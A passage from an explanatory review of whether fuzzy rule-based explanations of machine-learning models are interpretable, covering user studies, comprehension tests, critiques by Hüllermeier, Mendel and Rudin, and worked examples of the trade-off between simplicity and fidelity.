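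In all three fields, the specialists rated the fuzzy rules significantly higher than lists of SHAP values (p < 0.005). Ratings for the fuzzy rules did not differ significantly from those for Anchors rules, which have sharp numeric thresholds. The survey is therefore evidence for rules over lists of SHAP values, but not for fuzzy words over exact numbers. The p-values are only a rough guide, because the tests assume independent ratings but each specialist rated every format on the same ten cases.

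The SHAP lists were also a weak baseline, because they put the numbers into a sentence, such as "Glucose is 162 (value −0.582)", whereas people usually see SHAP values as a bar chart. *Evaluating the interpretability of a hierarchical fuzzy rule-based model for shipbreaking* (2025) reports that, in studies at the Dutch inspectorate for transport and the environment, staff tended to prefer simple text together with simplified SHAP charts.

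A more direct comparison of words and numbers comes from Stepin, Alonso-Moral and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study on how humans appreciate automated counterfactual explanations*. They used a fuzzy classifier that identifies eight styles of beer from colour, bitterness and strength. Each explanation described a change that would turn one style into another. Two methods used only words, and one of these often produced long lists of alternatives, such as "low or low-medium". The third gave a direction and an exact number, as in "smaller (0.085)". In the first survey, 18 people rated all three methods on five beers, again from 1 to 7:

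| Average rating | Words, shorter | Words, longer | Direction and number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 5.70 | 4.21 | 5.67 |
| Informativeness | 4.64 | 5.09 | 4.94 |
| Trustworthiness | 4.63 | 4.50 | 4.87 |
| Accuracy | 4.56 | 4.51 | 5.02 |
| Relevance | 4.76 | 4.21 | 5.10 |

Numbers did not make the explanations noticeably less readable, and the versions with numbers scored higher than the shorter wording on the other four questions. In a second survey, 60 people each rated one method on a five-point scale. The shorter wording and the version with numbers scored almost the same on trustworthiness (3.38 and 3.35) and satisfaction (3.10 and 3.22). Many participants were researchers in computer science or explainable AI, so people without technical training might answer differently.

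The shorter wording can leave out whether a value would have to rise or fall. For one of the beers, a barleywine with 9.6% alcohol, it reads "Beer style would be IPA if strength were high". The classifier counts 9.6% as "very high", so the strength would have to fall, but a reader who doesn't know this could easily think it would have to rise.

Stepin and colleagues also tested a formula for the complexity of an explanation:

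$$\text{complexity} = \lambda\,\frac{\min(l, r)}{r} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_i \frac{t_i}{|T_i|}$$

Here $l$ is the length in characters, $r$ is a maximum length (150 in their example), and $|F|$ is the number of features in the data. For each feature mentioned, $t_i$ is the number of its labels that appear in the explanation and $|T_i|$ is its total number of labels. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5. Across the 15 explanations, more complex ones tended to be less readable (a rank correlation of −0.87) and less relevant (−0.69), but more informative (0.55). Complexity had no clear relation to trust. Shortening an explanation can therefore make it both easier to read and less useful.

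The number of rules is also an unreliable guide to what people find interpretable. At a conference on fuzzy systems in 2017, Razak and colleagues showed 25 attendees cards with three designs for classifying iris flowers. The flat design had 16 rules over all four features. The other two had 12 rules each, divided among three rule bases. In the parallel design, two rule bases handled two features each and a third combined their outputs. In the serial design, each rule base passed its output to the next, which added another feature. Nineteen attendees ranked the parallel design as the most interpretable, and only two chose the serial one. The flat design got five votes (ties were possible) and a slightly better average rank than the serial design, despite having more rules. But the attendees were specialists judging how the systems looked, and they did not have to predict an output.

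### Tests of comprehension

Readers can rate an explanation highly without understanding it. The specialists in the SHAP-Rule survey, for example, could have found "acetylene is average" simple without knowing that the reading was 582. Experiments that set tasks with right and wrong answers are rarer than surveys that collect ratings.

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, had inexperienced users answer questions about classifiers shown as decision tables, trees and two kinds of rules. The users answered more accurately, quickly and confidently with tables, and voted them the easiest to use. Tekin wrongly cites this experiment as showing that non-experts preferred rules. All of the formats had sharp conditions, but the result suggests that presenting small fuzzy rule bases as tables would be an easy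 improvement. For example, the 14 aircraft rules in the section on generating rules are easier to follow as a decision table than as a list.

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) asked 69 people 98 questions about trees. The most important factor was how deep in the tree they had to look for the answer. This supports the view that path length matters more than the size of the whole tree, at least for questions about single cases. Piltaver and colleagues also warn that equating low complexity with comprehensibility can produce models too simple to be either accurate or comprehensible.

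The user study closest to fuzzy rules had discouraging results. Fernández, Gámez and colleagues (2024), in *A User Study on the Utility of Context-aware Explanations*, asked 26 researchers in fuzzy systems to judge whether a fuzzy decision tree had classified beers correctly. The participants saw the tree, the membership degrees, the typical features of each beer style and an explanation in words. For half of them, the explanation also identified the features that were unusual for the predicted style.

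Each participant judged four beers, two of which the tree had misclassified. Sixteen of the 26 participants accepted each wrong answer. When the tree gave a correct answer with low confidence, 15 accepted it, about as many as accepted each wrong one. The extra information helped slightly at most. The group that saw this information took longer and rejected wrong answers in five of 26 judgements, compared with two of 26 in the other group. Even so, 65% of participants agreed that the information was useful for the task.

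Participants who accepted the tree's mistakes may still have understood its rules. An explanation can correctly describe how a tree reached a wrong answer, and noticing the error then requires knowledge of beer. But people often want explanations so they can catch errors, and here even specialists mostly failed to catch them.

Nobody seems to have tested whether people can predict a model's output better from fuzzy rules than from sharp ones. A simple experiment could ask three groups to predict the model's output for new patients, including some close to the decision boundary. One group would see only fuzzy labels, another the same labels with their crossing points, and the third a tree with thresholds in ordinary units. The group with only labels would probably do worst near the boundary, since the labels don't show where the prediction changes.

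### The dispute among fuzzy researchers

Some of the strongest doubts come from people who helped to develop fuzzy methods. Hüllermeier (2017), in *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems*, calls the interpretability of fuzzy models learned from data a myth. Hüllermeier argues that such models are "not at all more interpretable than any other type of model", and often less so.

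Hüllermeier's argument starts from the original purpose of fuzzy rules, which was to let experts write down what they knew. One expert needed eight rules to describe how strongly polyester takes up dye, based on temperature, time and dye concentration. An expert who writes the rules understands them from the start, but when a program extracts them from data, the human only receives the result. An accurate model usually needs many rules, which interact through weights and complicated voting. The labels depend on a random sample and its outliers, and the program adjusts them for accuracy, so there may be no word that fits. Showing readers the membership functions overloads them with technical detail, while showing only words assumes that suitable words exist. Hüllermeier adds that accurate decision trees are no easier to understand, since they can have hundreds of nodes.

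Even the expert's eight rules have faults. One predicts a high colour yield for medium temperature and high concentration, but another predicts a medium yield for the same conditions when the time is short. No rule covers low temperature with a long time and high concentration. A reader can find these problems in a few minutes because the list is so short, but would need a program to find them in a list of 176 rules.

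Mendel and Bonissone (2021) argue in *Critical Thinking About Explainable AI (XAI) for Rule-Based Fuzzy Systems* that it is not valid to explain the output of a Mamdani or TSK system by its if-then rules, because the output blends several consequents. The two conflicting rules illustrate this objection. At medium temperature, short time and high concentration, the predicted yield lies between "medium" and "high", and neither rule gives that answer. Mendel and Bonissone propose naming the few combinations of conditions that mattered most and describing them as symptomatic of the output, without presenting any single rule as the reason for it.

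Defenders of fuzzy rules have answers to much of this. *Fuzzy inference system with interpretable fuzzy rules* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a review of medical diagnosis, describes fuzzy rules as a powerful way to bridge the communication gap between people and AI, but that is a claim about potential and doesn't address Hüllermeier's reasons. Alonso and colleagues concede that using fuzzy sets is not enough to make a model interpretable, and rely on constraints such as those in the section on partitions. These constraints answer the complaint about drifting labels, particularly when an expert sets the labels and training doesn't change them, but they don't reduce the number of rules.

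The objection about blending applies fully to numeric outputs, but much less to a classifier in which the strongest rule alone determines the class. Hüllermeier points out that such a classifier loses much of the smooth interpolation that makes fuzzy systems attractive, and that fuzziness then only means that rules can apply to a degree.

Another reason fuzzy rules are largely absent from mainstream work on interpretability is that hardly anyone had compared them with current explanation methods, according to Tekin's account of a 2025 review by Pickering, Cohen and De Baets. Tekin's benchmark provides some of the missing comparisons for fidelity, but comparisons of how well people understand the rules are still largely missing.

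### Why not replace the black box?

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, Rudin (2019) objects to all surrogates. If a surrogate matched the black-box model perfectly, nobody would need the black-box model. If it matches in 90% of cases, it gives a wrong account of the other 10%. Rudin also disputes that readable models must be less accurate, particularly for tables with meaningful columns. For example, a list of three rules based on age, sex and number of prior offences predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS.

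This objection is strong for the kind of data used in most of the studies described so far. The aircraft rules, for example, were almost exactly as accurate as a boosted ensemble using the same three features, so an airport would have little reason to keep the ensemble. A replacement should be trained on the true classes, though, not on the old model's predictions.

Rudin's dilemma is less convincing where perfect rules exist but nobody can read them, as with the 12,802 exact rules for a small network in the section on neuro-fuzzy systems. Disagreement is also less of a problem for single predictions than the 10% figure suggests, because the analyst can run both the original model and the surrogate on the case and withhold the explanation if their predictions differ. However, the surrogate can still give the wrong reasons when the predictions agree.

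There are also situations in which a new model would not help:

- **The decision has already happened.** Someone who was refused a loan last year wants to know about the model that refused it.
- **The model belongs to someone else.** An auditor of COMPAS cannot replace it, and a more readable predictor would not reveal whether COMPAS relies on race.
- **The loss of accuracy matters.** If a readable model is half a percentage point less accurate, it makes 5,000 more errors in a million screenings.
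- **The inputs are not readable.** In an image, no single pixel has a meaning that a rule could use.
- **The model may have learned something new.** Researchers may want to know which pattern makes it more accurate than their own rules, if only to build a better readable model afterwards.

Replacing a black box with fuzzy rules doesn't ensure that people will understand the replacement. The Dutch inspectorate uses a random forest to predict which ships will soon be scrapped, so that inspectors can contact the owners before the ships end up on beaches in South Asia. Because the inspectors have to explain to each company why they chose it, *Evaluating the interpretability of a hierarchical fuzzy rule-based model for shipbreaking* trains a fuzzy model as a readable alternative. With 15 features and three labels each, a full grid would have had 14,348,907 rules, so the paper divides the model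 into smaller rule bases with meaningful intermediate results. The rules helped to explain single predictions but gave little idea of how the model worked as a whole, so the paper uses SHAP values to explain the fuzzy model's overall behavior.

### When simplicity costs accuracy

Redundant rules and conditions can be removed with little or no loss of fidelity. The aircraft rules shrank from 14 conditions to one without changing a prediction, and Tekin's pruning removed almost half of the rules with hardly any loss of fidelity. Simplifying can also improve fidelity on new cases if the discarded rules were based on only one or two examples. Once the redundancy is gone, each further cut leaves out part of the model's behaviour.

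An invented model shows the difference. It predicts "yes" when glucose and body-mass index, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, add up to more than 1. The patients are spread evenly over both ranges. Rules that cut sharply on one feature at a time can only approximate this slanted boundary with a staircase. In the table, each feature is divided into equal intervals, and "otherwise no" counts as a rule.

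| Intervals per feature | Rules in the full grid | Rules after merging | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 83.3% |
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 90% |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 95% |

Merging 100 rules into ten changes no predictions, but going from ten merged rules to three lowers fidelity by almost 12 percentage points because the steps become coarser.

Fuzzy rules can avoid this particular conflict. Suppose each feature has two labels, "low" and "high", with degrees $1-x$ and $x$, where $x$ is the feature's rescaled value. Four rules are then enough. High glucose and high body-mass index each count for "yes", and low glucose and low body-mass index each count for "no". If $g$ and $b$ are the two rescaled values, the total for "yes" is $g + b$ and the total for "no" is $2 - g - b$. A reader can think of these totals as points for and against. "Yes" wins exactly when $g + b$ is greater than 1, and fidelity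 is 100%. This short list works because its rules overlap and vote, which also makes large rule bases hard to follow.

If glucose counted twice as much, the model would predict "yes" when $2g + b$ exceeded 1.5. The same four rules would still match it exactly if the two glucose rules had a weight of 2. For a patient with $g = 0.7$ and $b = 0.2$, the weighted rules predict "yes" and the unweighted rules predict "no". The two lists look identical unless the analyst prints the weights.
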